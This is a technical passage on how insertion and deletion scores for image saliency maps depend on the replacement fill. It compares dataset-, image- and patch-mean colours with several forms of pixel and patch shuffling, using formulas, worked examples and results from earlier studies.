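# Shuffling versus Mean-Colour Replacement in Insertion and Deletion Tests of Image Explanations

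## How insertion and deletion scores are computed

Insertion and deletion tests measure how well a saliency map accounts for an image classifier's output. The classifier, nowadays nearly always a neural network, takes in a picture and returns a score for each class it has learned, such as "goldfish" or "truck". A saliency map gives each pixel in the picture a number for how much it mattered to one of those scores. Dozens of explanation methods produce such maps. Grad-CAM combines activations and gradients from inside the network, Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference picture to the real one, and RISE runs the network on many randomly masked copies of the picture. These methods often produce different maps for the same picture, and there is no ground truth for which pixels the network relied on, so researchers test the maps indirectly. They remove the regions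 that a map scores highest and check whether the classifier's confidence drops sharply, or they put those regions back first and check how soon it recovers.

A classifier requires a value at every pixel, so the tester has to fill in whatever is removed. The rule for doing this is called the replacement. Mean-colour replacement fills the removed region with one average colour. Shuffling keeps the picture's own pixels but moves them, singly or in whole patches, to random positions. The resulting images look very different, and the scores are computed from the classifier's response to them, so the replacement can affect both the scores and which explanation method is judged better.

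### From class scores to a curve

For each class $c$ the network first computes a raw score $z_c$, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In removal tests, the goldfish probability can fall either because the goldfish logit drops or because the material filling the gap raises the logit of another class.

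Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the deletion and insertion scores along with their explanation method, and they track the probability. The deletion score takes five steps, here for an image cut into patches (square blocks of pixels, or single pixels in the limit):

1. Sort the patches by saliency, highest first.
2. Run the classifier on the intact image and record the probability of the target class, usually the class it ranks top.
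3. Fill the highest-ranked patch with the replacement, run the classifier again and record the new probability.
4. Carry on down the ranking until nothing of the original is left.
5. Plot the probabilities against the fraction removed and take the area under the curve.

In deletion, a good map makes the probability fall early, so a lower score is better. Insertion starts with a fully replaced image and restores the patches in the same order, most important first, so a good map makes the probability rise early and a higher score is better.

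In symbols, let $x$ be the image, $n$ the number of patches and $T_k$ the set of the $k$ highest-ranked ones. Let $r$ be the replacement image, a full-size picture that holds at each position whatever would stand in for the original pixel there. For any set $S$ of patches, $x_S$ is the image that shows $x$ inside $S$ and $r$ everywhere else. With $p$ for the target-class probability, the two curves are

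$$D_k = p(x_{\overline{T_k}}), \qquad I_k = p(x_{T_k}), \qquad k = 0, 1, \ldots, n$$

where $\overline{T_k}$ means all patches outside $T_k$. The trapezoidal rule gives the area under either curve $h$:

$$A(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{h_{k-1}+h_k}{2}$$

Take an invented photograph of a goldfish in four patches, which the map ranks A, B, C, D.

| Patches changed | Originals left in deletion | Probability | Originals restored in insertion | Probability |
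|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D | 0.9 | none | 0.1 |
| 1 | B, C, D | 0.5 | A | 0.6 |
| 2 | C, D | 0.2 | A, B | 0.8 |
| 3 | D | 0.1 | A, B, C | 0.9 |
| 4 | none | 0.1 | A, B, C, D | 0.9 |

The deletion curve has four trapezoids with mean heights 0.7, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.1. Their sum is 1.3, which divided by four gives a deletion score of 0.325. The insertion score, computed the same way, is 0.70. Suppose another map ranks B ahead of A, and removing B alone lowers the probability only to 0.8. From the second removal onwards, the images are the same for both maps, so the deletion curves differ at only one point, and the other map's deletion score is 0.4.

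In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) tested a vision transformer on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Grad-CAM scored 0.286 on deletion and 0.498 on insertion. TIS, which drops subsets of the transformer's input tokens, scored 0.142 on deletion and 0.638 on insertion.

Papers also sum the curve differently. Schinagl and colleagues average the values after each step and leave out the starting point, which would turn the 0.325 above into 0.225. The difference equals $(h_0-h_n)/2n$, so it depends only on the number of steps and the two ends of the curve. All explanation methods share those ends on a given image as long as $r$ stays the same, so the difference cannot change their ranking. It can distort a comparison between two replacements, because the classifier's output on the fully replaced image differs between them. The difference is negligible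 with 50,000 single-pixel steps but can reach 0.05 with ten steps.

Some studies stop the test before every pixel has been changed. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes studies that change only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. The area under a truncated curve is not comparable with the area under a full one, even for the same map and the same replacement.

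### Insertion is deletion read backwards

The insertion and deletion scores are closely related when every pixel has a single fixed substitute, as it does when the tester uses the dataset's mean colour. If the tester deletes the patches of the goldfish picture from least to most important, the original patches that remain are A, B, C, D, then A, B, C, then A, B, then A, then none. These are the insertion images from the table in reverse order, so the classifier returns the same probabilities for them.

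The general argument takes one line. Removing the $n-k$ lowest-ranked patches leaves the $k$ highest-ranked ones, so with $L_j$ for the least-first deletion curve after $j$ removals,

$$L_{n-k} = p(x_{T_k}) = I_k$$

Reading a curve backwards does not change its trapezoidal area, so an insertion score is also a least-first deletion score, and higher is better for both. With the sum that leaves out the starting point, the two areas differ slightly (0.8 against 0.6 in the example). *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) reports the same kind of equality for text, where removing words and building up a sentence gave identical areas for methods that score words one at a time.

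The identity still holds if the fill depends on which patches are missing, as long as it does not depend on the order in which they were removed or on a new random draw. Image-mean and patch-mean colours meet this condition if the tester computes them once from the intact image. Shuffling meets it if the tester draws one rearrangement per image and uses it at every step. If the tester draws a new rearrangement at each step, two images with the same surviving patches can have different fills, and the curves agree at best on average.

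The original RISE scores break the condition in another way, because Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant fill for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. The identity therefore can't be used to derive either score from the other. If a map does well on one score and badly on the other, the different fills may be the reason.

The random-order control removes or restores patches in random order. Because the reverse of a random order is also random, the control's insertion and deletion areas should be equal on average under a fixed substitute. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) reports insertion minus deletion for video classifiers, mostly with the dataset mean as the substitute. Its random control scores between −0.018 and −0.032, compared with 0.36 to 0.56 for the two strongest methods when they rank regions within frames. The control's scores are close to zero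 but negative on all three datasets, and a summation that drops one endpoint could produce such an offset.

### Other names for the same curves

Papers use several terms for these tests, the oldest of which is pixel flipping. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) uses it to mean replacing features with a placeholder value, from most to least relevant, which is deletion, and calls the area under the curve PF-AUC. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses it more loosely, for a family that includes both deletion and insertion.

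The term MoRF, "most relevant first", comes from *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015). *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) defines both MoRF and its counterpart LeRF, "least relevant first". Other papers use MIF and LIF, for most and least influential first. A MoRF or MIF curve is a deletion curve, and a LeRF or LIF curve is an insertion curve in reverse, provided that the replacement meets the condition above and both curves continue until the whole image has been replaced or restored.

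The direction of "better" can flip with the name. Samek and colleagues measure the area *over* the MoRF curve, the AOPC, which is the average drop from the starting score:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right)$$

Here $f$ is the class score, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals and $L$ is the number of removals. The result is averaged over all test images. For the goldfish deletion curve, the formula gives 0.54, and higher is better. The names of the removal orders are also used in ROAR, a different test in which the experimenter retrains the classifier on the altered images before measuring its accuracy.

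### Only the order of the values counts

The scores depend on the saliency map only through the sets $T_k$, which are determined by the ranking of the patches, not the size of their saliency values. A map with values 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 for patches A to D therefore gets the same scores as one with 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, although a person looking at them would conclude that only A mattered in the first and that all four patches mattered about equally in the second.

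Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, centrally argue that the two scores, which they call DAUC and IAUC, are insufficient by themselves because a map's appearance can change a great deal while its ranking stays the same. They propose additional measures of how sparse a map is and how well its values are calibrated. Because only the ranking affects the scores, Schinagl and colleagues train a network to output good rankings directly, using a smooth approximation of sorting.

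The criticism that the scores ignore magnitudes matters little when comparing replacements, because the tester uses the same map and pixel order for both and changes only the fill. The ranking does need care. DEEL-AI, which publishes the explanation toolkit Xplique, warns users not to take absolute values of maps with negative entries, since strongly negative pixels would then rank near the top. Ties also need a fixed rule, or two programs can give the same map different scores.

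### What has stood in for removed pixels

The replacement $r$ affects every point on both curves except the intact image, and it determines where insertion begins. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts at the real picture, whereas insertion started, in its experiments, from a pure black image far from anything in the data. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) also leans toward deletion, because the first few steps largely determine either score. This argument is reasonable for those early steps, but when both tests use the same $r$, they run between the same two images, and deletion ends where insertion began.

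The earliest version of the test, pixel flipping, was used on images with binary pixels, according to Samek and colleagues, so each pixel had only one possible replacement. For colour images, where many replacements are possible, Samek and colleagues filled 9×9 regions with uniformly random values, repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance, and stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. They chose random values because they held that a region should count as relevant if overwriting it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and they did not want to tie the test to one specialised way of removing information.

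Fong and Vedaldi (2017) considered mean colour as a way to delete image regions in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. Their explanation method searches for the smallest region whose deletion destroys the class score, or the smallest region that preserves the score. They also considered Gaussian noise and blur, and used blur unless they specified otherwise, partly because constant colours and noise more easily create artefacts through sharp contrasts.

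A year later, Petsiuk and colleagues defined the insertion and deletion scores and chose a different fill for each, based on how the classifier reacted to it. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because restoring an oval region onto a blank canvas could make the classifier predict a balloon. They also reported that blur gave higher insertion scores for all methods. For deletion they set removed pixels to a constant instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

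The algorithm in the supplement to *RISE* sets that constant to 0, which is black if the pixels are raw intensities. Many pipelines first subtract the dataset's mean colour, which makes 0 the mean colour. Current software has the same ambiguity. For example, the Insertion metric in Xplique uses a default fill of 0.0 and ten steps, and it also accepts a function in place of the fill value. Whether the default fill is black or the dataset mean therefore depends on the user's preprocessing, and a paper that reports only "default settings" doesn't specify which was used.

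Researchers have not settled on one fill since then. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, filled removed pixels with a simple inpainting algorithm to avoid visual artefacts. In 2026 Trędowicz and colleagues made the dataset mean their standard fill, while Schinagl and colleagues averaged every score over three fills (black, the ImageNet mean and a blurred copy) and did not include shuffling. Averaging makes a result less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but it hides whether a method's lead holds under each fill. Schinagl and colleagues give the separate results in their supplement.

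## What mean-colour replacement removes and keeps

"Mean colour" can refer to three different averages, and they leave very different amounts of the picture behind. Let $x_i$ be the colour of pixel $i$ (its red, green and blue values) in an image of $P$ pixels, let $q$ be a patch with $|q|$ pixels, and let the training set hold $N$ images $x^{(1)}, \ldots, x^{(N)}$ of the same size. The dataset mean, image mean and patch mean are then

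$$\mu_{\text{data}} = \frac{1}{NP}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{P} x^{(m)}_i, \qquad \mu_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} x_i, \qquad \mu_q = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q} x_i$$

The dataset mean is a single colour for a whole benchmark. For ImageNet it is a slightly warm grey, which *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives as (124, 116, 104) on a 0–255 scale. The image mean differs from picture to picture. For a goldfish in a tank, it would be close to the colour of the water. The patch mean differs from patch to patch, so replacing every patch with its own mean produces a coarse mosaic of the original. A 224×224 image divided into 16×16-pixel patches becomes a 14×14 thumbnail, with 588 colour values instead of 150,528. Replacing every patch with the image mean would leave three values that depend on the picture, and using the dataset mean would leave none.

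Papers don't use these names consistently. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) compares eleven replacements, including the dataset mean, which it calls "mean", and the image mean, which it calls "local mean". "Local mean" is easy to misread because "local permutation", in the same list, refers to a limited area of the image. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) uses "mean" for the patch mean. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi) fills with the ImageNet mean and calls this "grey-out". A finding about "mean" replacement in one paper may therefore not apply to "mean" replacement in another.

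### When a fill of zero is the dataset mean

As with the constant fill in *RISE*, zero can mean black or the dataset mean. Which one it is depends on whether the pipeline has already normalised each colour channel, by subtracting the dataset mean and dividing by the dataset's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_{\text{data}}}{\sigma}$$

Setting $\tilde{x}_i = 0$ gives $x_i = \mu_{\text{data}}$, while black becomes $-\mu_{\text{data}}/\sigma$. Other pipelines rescale pixels to between −1 and 1 without using the dataset's statistics, so zero corresponds to 127.5 in every channel, a neutral grey near but not equal to the ImageNet mean. Picard and colleagues list "zero" and "mean" as separate fills, which makes sense only if they wrote the zeros on a scale where zero isn't the dataset mean.

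Tokas and colleagues describe the ImageNet mean as a neutral colour that should carry no information under this normalisation. That is roughly true in the first layer of a convolutional network, which computes weighted sums over small neighbourhoods of pixels. Inside a region of zeros, these sums are zero, apart from any constant the layer adds. The description no longer holds in deeper layers. Balasubramanian and Feizi show activations from ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, for a dog photograph with a grey square in the middle. After a few layers, the activations inside the square are no longer zero, and artefacts appear along its edges, where the filters cover both the fill and the photograph.

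### Variance within patches and between patches

The difference between the patch mean and a single global colour has an exact form. For one colour channel, the variance of the pixels in an image splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_i (x_i-\mu_{\text{image}})^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{P}\sum_q\sum_{i\in q}(x_i-\mu_q)^2}_{W,\ \text{within patches}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{P}\sum_q |q|\,(\mu_q-\mu_{\text{image}})^2}_{B,\ \text{between patches}}$$

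This follows from writing each deviation $x_i-\mu_{\text{image}}$ as $(x_i-\mu_q)+(\mu_q-\mu_{\text{image}})$, squaring it, and summing. The cross terms cancel because the deviations from a patch's own mean add up to zero.

Filling every patch with its own mean sets $W$ to zero and leaves $B$ exactly as it was. Filling every patch with one global colour sets both to zero. The same algebra gives the average squared change per pixel when the tester replaces the whole image:

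- patch mean: $W$
- image mean: $W + B$
- dataset mean: $W + B + (\mu_{\text{image}}-\mu_{\text{data}})^2$

Replacing each patch with its mean colour changes the image less, in squared distance, than replacing it with any other flat colour. It is therefore the gentlest of the three methods and also the least effective at removing image content.

Take an invented greyscale image of 16 pixels in four patches, each with two rows of two pixels.

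| Patch | Top row | Bottom row | Patch mean | Variance inside the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200, 180 | 220, 200 | 200 | 200 |
| B | 100, 140 | 100, 140 | 120 | 400 |
| C | 60, 60 | 100, 100 | 80 | 400 |
| D | 40, 40 | 40, 40 | 40 | 0 |

The image mean is 110. The within-patch part $W$ is the average of the last column, 250. The patch means lie 90, 10, 30 and 70 away from 110, so $B$ is 3,500 and the total variance is 3,750. Patch-mean replacement removes 7% of this variance. It doesn't change patch D, however important that patch was to the classifier. Setting every pixel to 110 reduces the variance to zero. Using a dataset mean of, say, 115 does the same, but raises the average squared change slightly, to 3,775.

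These percentages measure brightness and colour, but a classifier may depend on features that contribute little to either. Patch B holds a vertical edge and patch C a horizontal one, and the patch mean erases both. If a network recognises an animal mainly by the texture of its fur, the patch mean could remove most of what the network uses while keeping 93% of the variance.

A global colour removes both parts of the variance only inside the filled area. Halfway through a deletion test, the picture still has all the contrast among the remaining patches, plus any contrast between those patches and the fill.

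### The effect of segment size

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so a small patch is usually more uniform than a large one. Dividing patches into smaller ones never increases $W$, and in photographs it nearly always reduces it. In the invented image, if all 16 pixels form one patch, the patch mean equals the image mean and replacement removes all the variance. With two patches (A with B, and C with D) it removes a third, with four it removes 7%, and with single pixels it removes nothing, because the mean of one pixel is the pixel itself. The patch mean is therefore useless in a test that removes pixels one at a time. Patch size does not affect the dataset mean or the image mean.

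Sokol and Flach studied the problem in LIME, an explanation method that fits a simple linear model to a classifier's scores on many copies of a picture, each with some segments hidden. Segments are irregular patches that often follow edges in the picture, and LIME hides each one by filling it with its own mean colour. In their example, a classifier gave a photograph an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. When they filled every segment but one with its mean colour, the probability was still 77%. When they filled the same segments with black, it fell to 9%. The example shows how recognisable a picture can remain after mean-colour replacement, though it is one photograph from a 2020 paper and a current network might react differently.

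They also ran a larger experiment on 100 random images from the ImageNet validation set, using the Inception v3 network. They cut each image into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 segments with SLIC, an algorithm that clusters pixels by colour, and filled a growing number of segments, with 20 random selections at each step. They tested eight fills: black, white, red, green, blue, pink, a separate random colour for each segment, and the segment's own mean colour. For each fill, they measured the average squared difference between the top class's probability before and after filling.

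Filling each segment with its own mean colour changed the probability less than any other fill, and the gap widened as the segments became smaller. The six fixed colours and the random colours all gave very similar curves. Sokol and Flach attribute the mean colour's small effect partly to edges, since slight colour differences between neighbouring segments can preserve the outlines of objects. But a mosaic of random colours has those boundaries too, usually with more contrast, and it didn't preserve the class probability. The boundaries alone are therefore probably not enough, and the prediction probably also depends on having roughly the right colours in the right places, which is the between-patch part of the variance. This inference is uncertain because random colours also add false contrasts that could push the classifier towards other classes.

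Sokol and Flach concluded that mean colouring should be avoided, but their evidence supports this only for the patch mean. They didn't test the dataset mean or the image mean, and none of their fixed colours was a mid-grey. Their segments also make the patch mean look somewhat worse than it would with square patches, because SLIC groups similar colours together, which keeps $W$ small. The journal version, *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (Sokol and Flach, 2024), still lists sensitivity to segment size and fill colour among its main results.

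### Regions close to the fill colour

A single global colour avoids the mosaic, but it cannot remove a region that already has that colour. If $r_i = x_i$ for every pixel in a patch, the removal changes neither the picture nor the classifier's output. The deletion curve stays flat at that step even if the classifier depends heavily on the patch. Objects close to the fill colour are also hard to remove. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the examples of a grey stone obelisk for the ImageNet mean and black sunglasses for a black fill.

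Some explanation methods share this insensitivity. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient along its path by the difference between a pixel's value and that of the same pixel in a reference picture, so a pixel that matches the reference gets zero importance. With a black reference picture, this happens to every black pixel, and any other constant colour has the same effect on pixels of that colour. If the deletion test also replaces pixels with the reference colour, it can't reveal the omission, because replacing those pixels leaves the image unchanged.

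The image mean is more prone to this problem than the dataset mean when one colour dominates the picture. In the goldfish photograph, it would be close to the colour of the water, so removing water would have little effect, while removing the fish would leave what looks like a tank with a gap where the fish was, or with no fish at all. The dataset mean does not depend on the picture, which Picard and colleagues consider a requirement for a good replacement. It can still hide too little of an object close to its own grey, but that grey is the same for every image, so a tester can check in advance which objects are near it.

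Using several colours helps, because no region can be close to both black and white. Tokas and colleagues hide a concept such as "smiling" in a photograph to measure how much a model relies on it. For each image, they choose from seven fills, including black, white and the ImageNet mean, the one that best removes the concept according to a separate image-and-text model. This suits their purpose, but in an insertion or deletion test $r$ would vary between images depending on a second network's output, and that network's errors would affect the scores.

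### Classes associated with the fill colour

A global colour can also add evidence. Sokol and Flach point out that filling with one fixed colour assumes that the colour itself makes no class more likely. Balasubramanian and Feizi found classes for which this assumption fails. When they blacked out the bird in photographs, ResNet-50 often classified prairie grouse as "black grouse", and it mistook bee-eaters for kites or vultures. Their examples use black, but they expect grey to have the same effect wherever a closely related class is associated with grey.

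The effect on the target probability can be large. Suppose only two classes matter, with logits of 5 for prairie grouse and 3 for black grouse. The softmax gives prairie grouse a probability of 88%. If the fill raises the black grouse logit to 7 and leaves the prairie grouse logit at 5, that probability falls to 12%. The deletion curve would show a steep drop, and the tester would credit the map with finding something the classifier relied on.

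Picard and colleagues tested neutrality by giving a ResNet50V2 pictures filled entirely with the replacement. A neutral fill should produce nearly equal logits for all classes. They tried eight fills, and for most of them the network confidently predicted some class. This check takes seconds for any constant colour, but it covers only the fully replaced picture. A colour that is neutral on its own could still favour a class when part of the original picture remains.

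### Outlines that survive the filling

Even a perfectly neutral colour leaves a boundary where the filled area meets the rest of the picture. If the filled area has the shape of the object, the classifier may recognise the object from its silhouette.

Balasubramanian and Feizi measured this with ResNet-50 and outlines of the objects in ImageNet pictures. They took images that the network classified correctly, filled the object exactly to its edge and recorded the accuracy. As a control, they cut each object-shaped mask into four 112×112-pixel pieces and moved each piece to the opposite corner, which keeps the filled area the same size but destroys its shape. They compared black and ImageNet-mean fills with layer masking, their own technique, which hides the region at every layer of the network so that it processes only the visible pixels. The broken mask normally gives higher accuracy because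 it uncovers parts of the object. A small gap between the two masks therefore suggests that the silhouette helped the network classify the image.

For sunglasses and obelisks, the gap was much smaller with black or grey than with layer masking. For some classes, such as T-shirts, it could be negative, meaning that the network did better when a shirt-shaped area was filled in than when pieces of the shirt were visible. The colour problem contributes to some of these results, because sunglasses and obelisks are close in colour to the fills as well as having distinctive shapes. A ResNet-50 trained on images with grey patches performed far better with grey fills in general, but still appeared to use the outline for sunglasses and megaliths.

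The outline left by mean-colour replacement is a problem for deletion tests because the more precisely a saliency map picks out the object, the more precisely the fill traces its silhouette partway through the test. Larger patches make the outline coarser but also cover some of the surroundings. Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that a plain rectangle might also suggest a box or a crate.

Scattered patches create a misleading pattern of their own. In another experiment, Balasubramanian and Feizi filled 16×16 patches with the ImageNet mean and measured the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve, where a lower value means faster damage. They ranked the patches with ready-made maps of the important regions in each picture. Removing the most important patches first gave 0.374, while removing patches in random order gave 0.240 and so did more damage. They attribute this to scattered patches looking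 like a maze or a crossword, both of which are ImageNet classes, whereas the important patches tend to form one connected area. Two other results fit that explanation. Removing the most important regions first did more damage than random order when the regions were irregular SLIC segments (0.234 against 0.418), and also when they were square patches removed with layer masking (0.484 against 0.577).

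## What shuffling removes and keeps

Shuffling fills a gap with the picture's own colours, so it brings in no grey or black that the classifier might associate with another class. What it destroys is the arrangement of those colours, and how much of the arrangement goes depends on which pieces move and how far. There are four main versions:

- Pixel shuffling within a patch moves single pixels to random positions inside their own patch.
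- Pixel shuffling within a neighbourhood does the same inside a larger window, for example 64×64 pixels.
- Pixel shuffling across the image lets a pixel land anywhere.
- Patch shuffling moves whole patches and leaves the inside of each one intact.

Papers use the word "local" for different kinds of shuffling. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) uses "local shuffling" for moving pixels within a patch and "global shuffling" for moving whole patches. Picard and colleagues use "local permutation" for moving pixels within a limited area, but don't give its size. *Semantic-Constraint Matching Transformer for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2023) uses "local patch shuffle" for moving whole patches within a block of four.

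*Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) points out that, for images 32 pixels wide, patch shuffling with a patch size of 1 is a full pixel shuffle, while a patch size of 32 leaves the image unchanged.

### Properties that survive a rearrangement

A shuffle is a permutation $\pi$ of positions, so position $i$ of the new picture holds the original pixel $x_{\pi(i)}$. Every original pixel appears exactly once, so the colour histogram, which counts how many pixels have each colour, stays the same, and so do the mean colour and the variance. This is true of all four versions when the tester replaces the whole image.

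Shuffling pixels within each patch preserves the patch's histogram and hence its mean, so the variance within patches ($W$) and between patches ($B$) is unchanged. Averaging each shuffled patch would give exactly the mosaic that patch-mean replacement produces, so shuffling within patches can't remove any information that patch-mean replacement keeps. Likewise, shuffling pixels across the whole image can't remove any information that replacement with the image mean keeps. A classifier might still recognise the smooth mosaic more easily than the noisy, shuffled one, since information can be present in a form that the network doesn't use.

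Measured by squared distance, though, shuffling changes the picture twice as much as mean replacement does. A pixel's average squared distance from the mean of its pool is the pool's variance, while the average squared distance between two pixels picked at random from the pool is twice that variance. The change per pixel is therefore $2W$ for shuffling within patches and $2(W+B)$ for shuffling across the image. For the invented 16-pixel image, shuffling within patches gives 500, compared with 250 for the patch mean, and shuffling across the image gives 7,500, compared with 3,750 for the image mean.

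Shuffling across the image also turns differences between patches into differences within them. With $P$ pixels in equal patches of $m$ pixels, the between-patch variance after a random shuffle is on average

$$B' = \frac{W+B}{m}\cdot\frac{P-m}{P-1}$$

Shuffling pixels across the whole image reduces the variance of the patch means. In the 16-pixel image, this variance falls from 3,500 to 750. In a 224×224 image with 16×16 patches, it falls to 0.4% of the total variance, so the shuffled image looks like an almost uniform field of its mean colour from a distance and like noise up close.

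Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. After a shuffle across the image, the expected correlation between them is $-1/(P-1)$, which is practically zero. After a shuffle within patches, the correlation between two pixels of the same patch averages

$$\frac{B - W/(m-1)}{W+B}$$

This is 0.91 in the 16-pixel image, because most of its variance lies between patches, where the shuffle has no effect.

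Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across a picture. A sky that darkens slowly towards the top has low frequencies, and fur has high ones. The total power above frequency zero is proportional to the variance, which shuffling doesn't change, so a shuffle can only move power between frequencies. Most of a photograph's power is at low frequencies. Shuffling pixels across the whole image spreads this power evenly over all frequencies, whereas shuffling them within patches evens out only the fine detail. Shuffling whole patches keeps the fine detail, scrambles the coarse structure, and adds sharp edges where unrelated patches meet.

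Texture and shape are harder to define. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and shape as contours and spatial arrangement, from an object's outline down to its parts. In the table below, layout means where things are in the picture. The entries describe a fully replaced image.

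| Replacement | Colour histogram | Mean colour | Variance | Correlation of neighbours | Spatial frequencies | Texture | Shape | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | one colour | lost | zero | undefined | none | lost | lost | lost |
| Image mean | one colour | kept | zero | undefined | none | lost | lost | lost |
| Patch mean | one colour per patch | kept in each patch | $B$ only | perfect inside patches | coarse kept, block edges added | lost below patch size | coarse outlines kept | kept |
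| Pixels within a patch | kept in each patch | kept in each patch | $W$ and $B$ kept | lower, but high if $B$ dominates | coarse kept, fine evened out | lost below patch size | coarse outlines kept | kept |
| Pixels within a neighbourhood | kept in each window | kept in each window | total kept | lower still | only those coarser than the window kept | lost below window size | only very coarse outlines kept | roughly kept |
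| Pixels across the image | kept | kept | total kept, nearly all within patches | about zero | flat | lost | lost | lost |
| Whole patches | kept | kept | $W$ and $B$ kept | kept inside patches, broken at edges | fine kept, coarse scrambled, block edges added | kept up to patch size | small parts kept, outline lost | lost |

Burgert and colleagues measured some of these properties for patch shuffling on a 6×6 grid, using 800 ImageNet pictures. Both of their texture measures, local variance and high-frequency energy, stayed at 1.000 relative to the original. But they cap these measures at 1, so the scores can't show energy added by the new block edges. Their shape score, which averages two position-by-position comparisons of edges, dropped to 0.176. Moving a patch lowers this score even if every contour inside the patch survives.

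### Where the new content comes from

Shuffling pixels within a patch fills the removed patch with its own pixels. The other versions of shuffling can take replacement content from the removed regions alone or from the whole image.

If removed patches only trade places with each other, then after 50 removals all 50 are still in the image, each in the wrong place unless it happened to land where it started. The deletion curve then measures how much moving the patches lowers the class probability, rather than how the classifier performs without them.

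The alternative is to shuffle the whole image once and fill the gaps from the shuffled copy, so that each gap receives a random patch from all $n$. With $k$ patches removed, a gap has a $(n-k)/n$ chance of duplicating a patch that is still visible, so nearly all the early gaps hold duplicates. On a 14×14 grid with 20 of the 196 patches removed, about 18 gaps would duplicate visible patches and two would show removed ones. In the goldfish photograph, replacing a patch of water could add a second copy of the fish's eye and raise the goldfish probability.

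Insertion has the same problem in reverse. The fully shuffled starting picture already contains every patch, so restoring the eye to its proper place usually creates a duplicate. The misplaced copy stays until the test restores the patch that belongs in its position. Duplicates matter much less in pixel shuffling, where each duplicate is a single pixel.

Picard and colleagues describe their "permutation" fill as shuffling the target pixels throughout the entire image. This could mean that the removed pixels trade places with each other or with any pixels in the image.

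### Patches that stay in place

If removed patches only swap places with each other, the first step of a deletion test that removes one patch at a time leaves the picture unchanged, however important the patch is, because there is no other removed patch to swap it with. The second step also changes nothing half the time, because one of the two possible orders leaves both patches where they were. In the four-patch goldfish example, removing patch A lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.5. With this kind of shuffling, the probability would stay at 0.9 after the first step for every saliency map. A ten-step test on a 14×14 grid mostly avoids the problem because it removes about 20 patches at a time, but a test that removes a few large segments one by one doesn't avoid it.

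A random permutation of $k$ items leaves one in place on average, whatever the value of $k$, because each item has a $1/k$ chance of landing where it started and $k \cdot 1/k = 1$. One unmoved pixel among the 256 in a 16×16 patch is negligible, but one unmoved patch among four is a quarter of the picture, and one in 24 shuffles leaves all four patches in place. If the tester uses a single shuffled copy of the image as the filling throughout, a patch that lands in its own position is never removed, even at the end of the deletion curve.

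The tester can reject any order that leaves a patch in place and draw again, which takes about three attempts on average. This doesn't help with a single patch, and it can't guarantee a visible change. Swapping two patches of clear sky barely changes the image, and shuffling the pixels within a uniformly coloured patch doesn't change it.

### One draw or several

If each image is shuffled once and that arrangement is used at every step, insertion stays equal to least-first deletion. The tester can't use a single arrangement when the removed patches are shuffled among themselves, because the pool of removed patches grows at every step. The tester must either draw a new order each time or fit each newly removed patch into the existing order, and neither keeps the two tests exactly equal.

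Drawing a new shuffle at each step also adds jitter to the curve, because the probability can rise when the later arrangement by chance looks more like a goldfish. Using one shuffle throughout avoids the jitter, but an odd arrangement then affects the whole curve. Averaging over several shuffles reduces both problems. Picard and colleagues don't say whether they redrew their shuffles or how many they averaged, so another researcher could not reproduce those two fills exactly from the written description.

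Another option is to use the same permutation for every image. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* does this to distort a whole dataset consistently. This would be a poor choice for a deletion test, because any quirk of that permutation would recur in every image and so would not average out over the dataset.

Two programming mistakes can silently change the replacement. One is to average the shuffled pictures and then run the classifier, instead of running it on each picture and averaging the probabilities. Over all possible orders, pictures shuffled within patches average to the patch-mean mosaic, and pictures shuffled across the image average to a flat image mean, so this mistake turns shuffling into mean-colour replacement. The other is to shuffle the red, green and blue values separately, which keeps each channel's histogram but gives pixels colours that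 were never in the picture.

### How classifiers respond to shuffled patches

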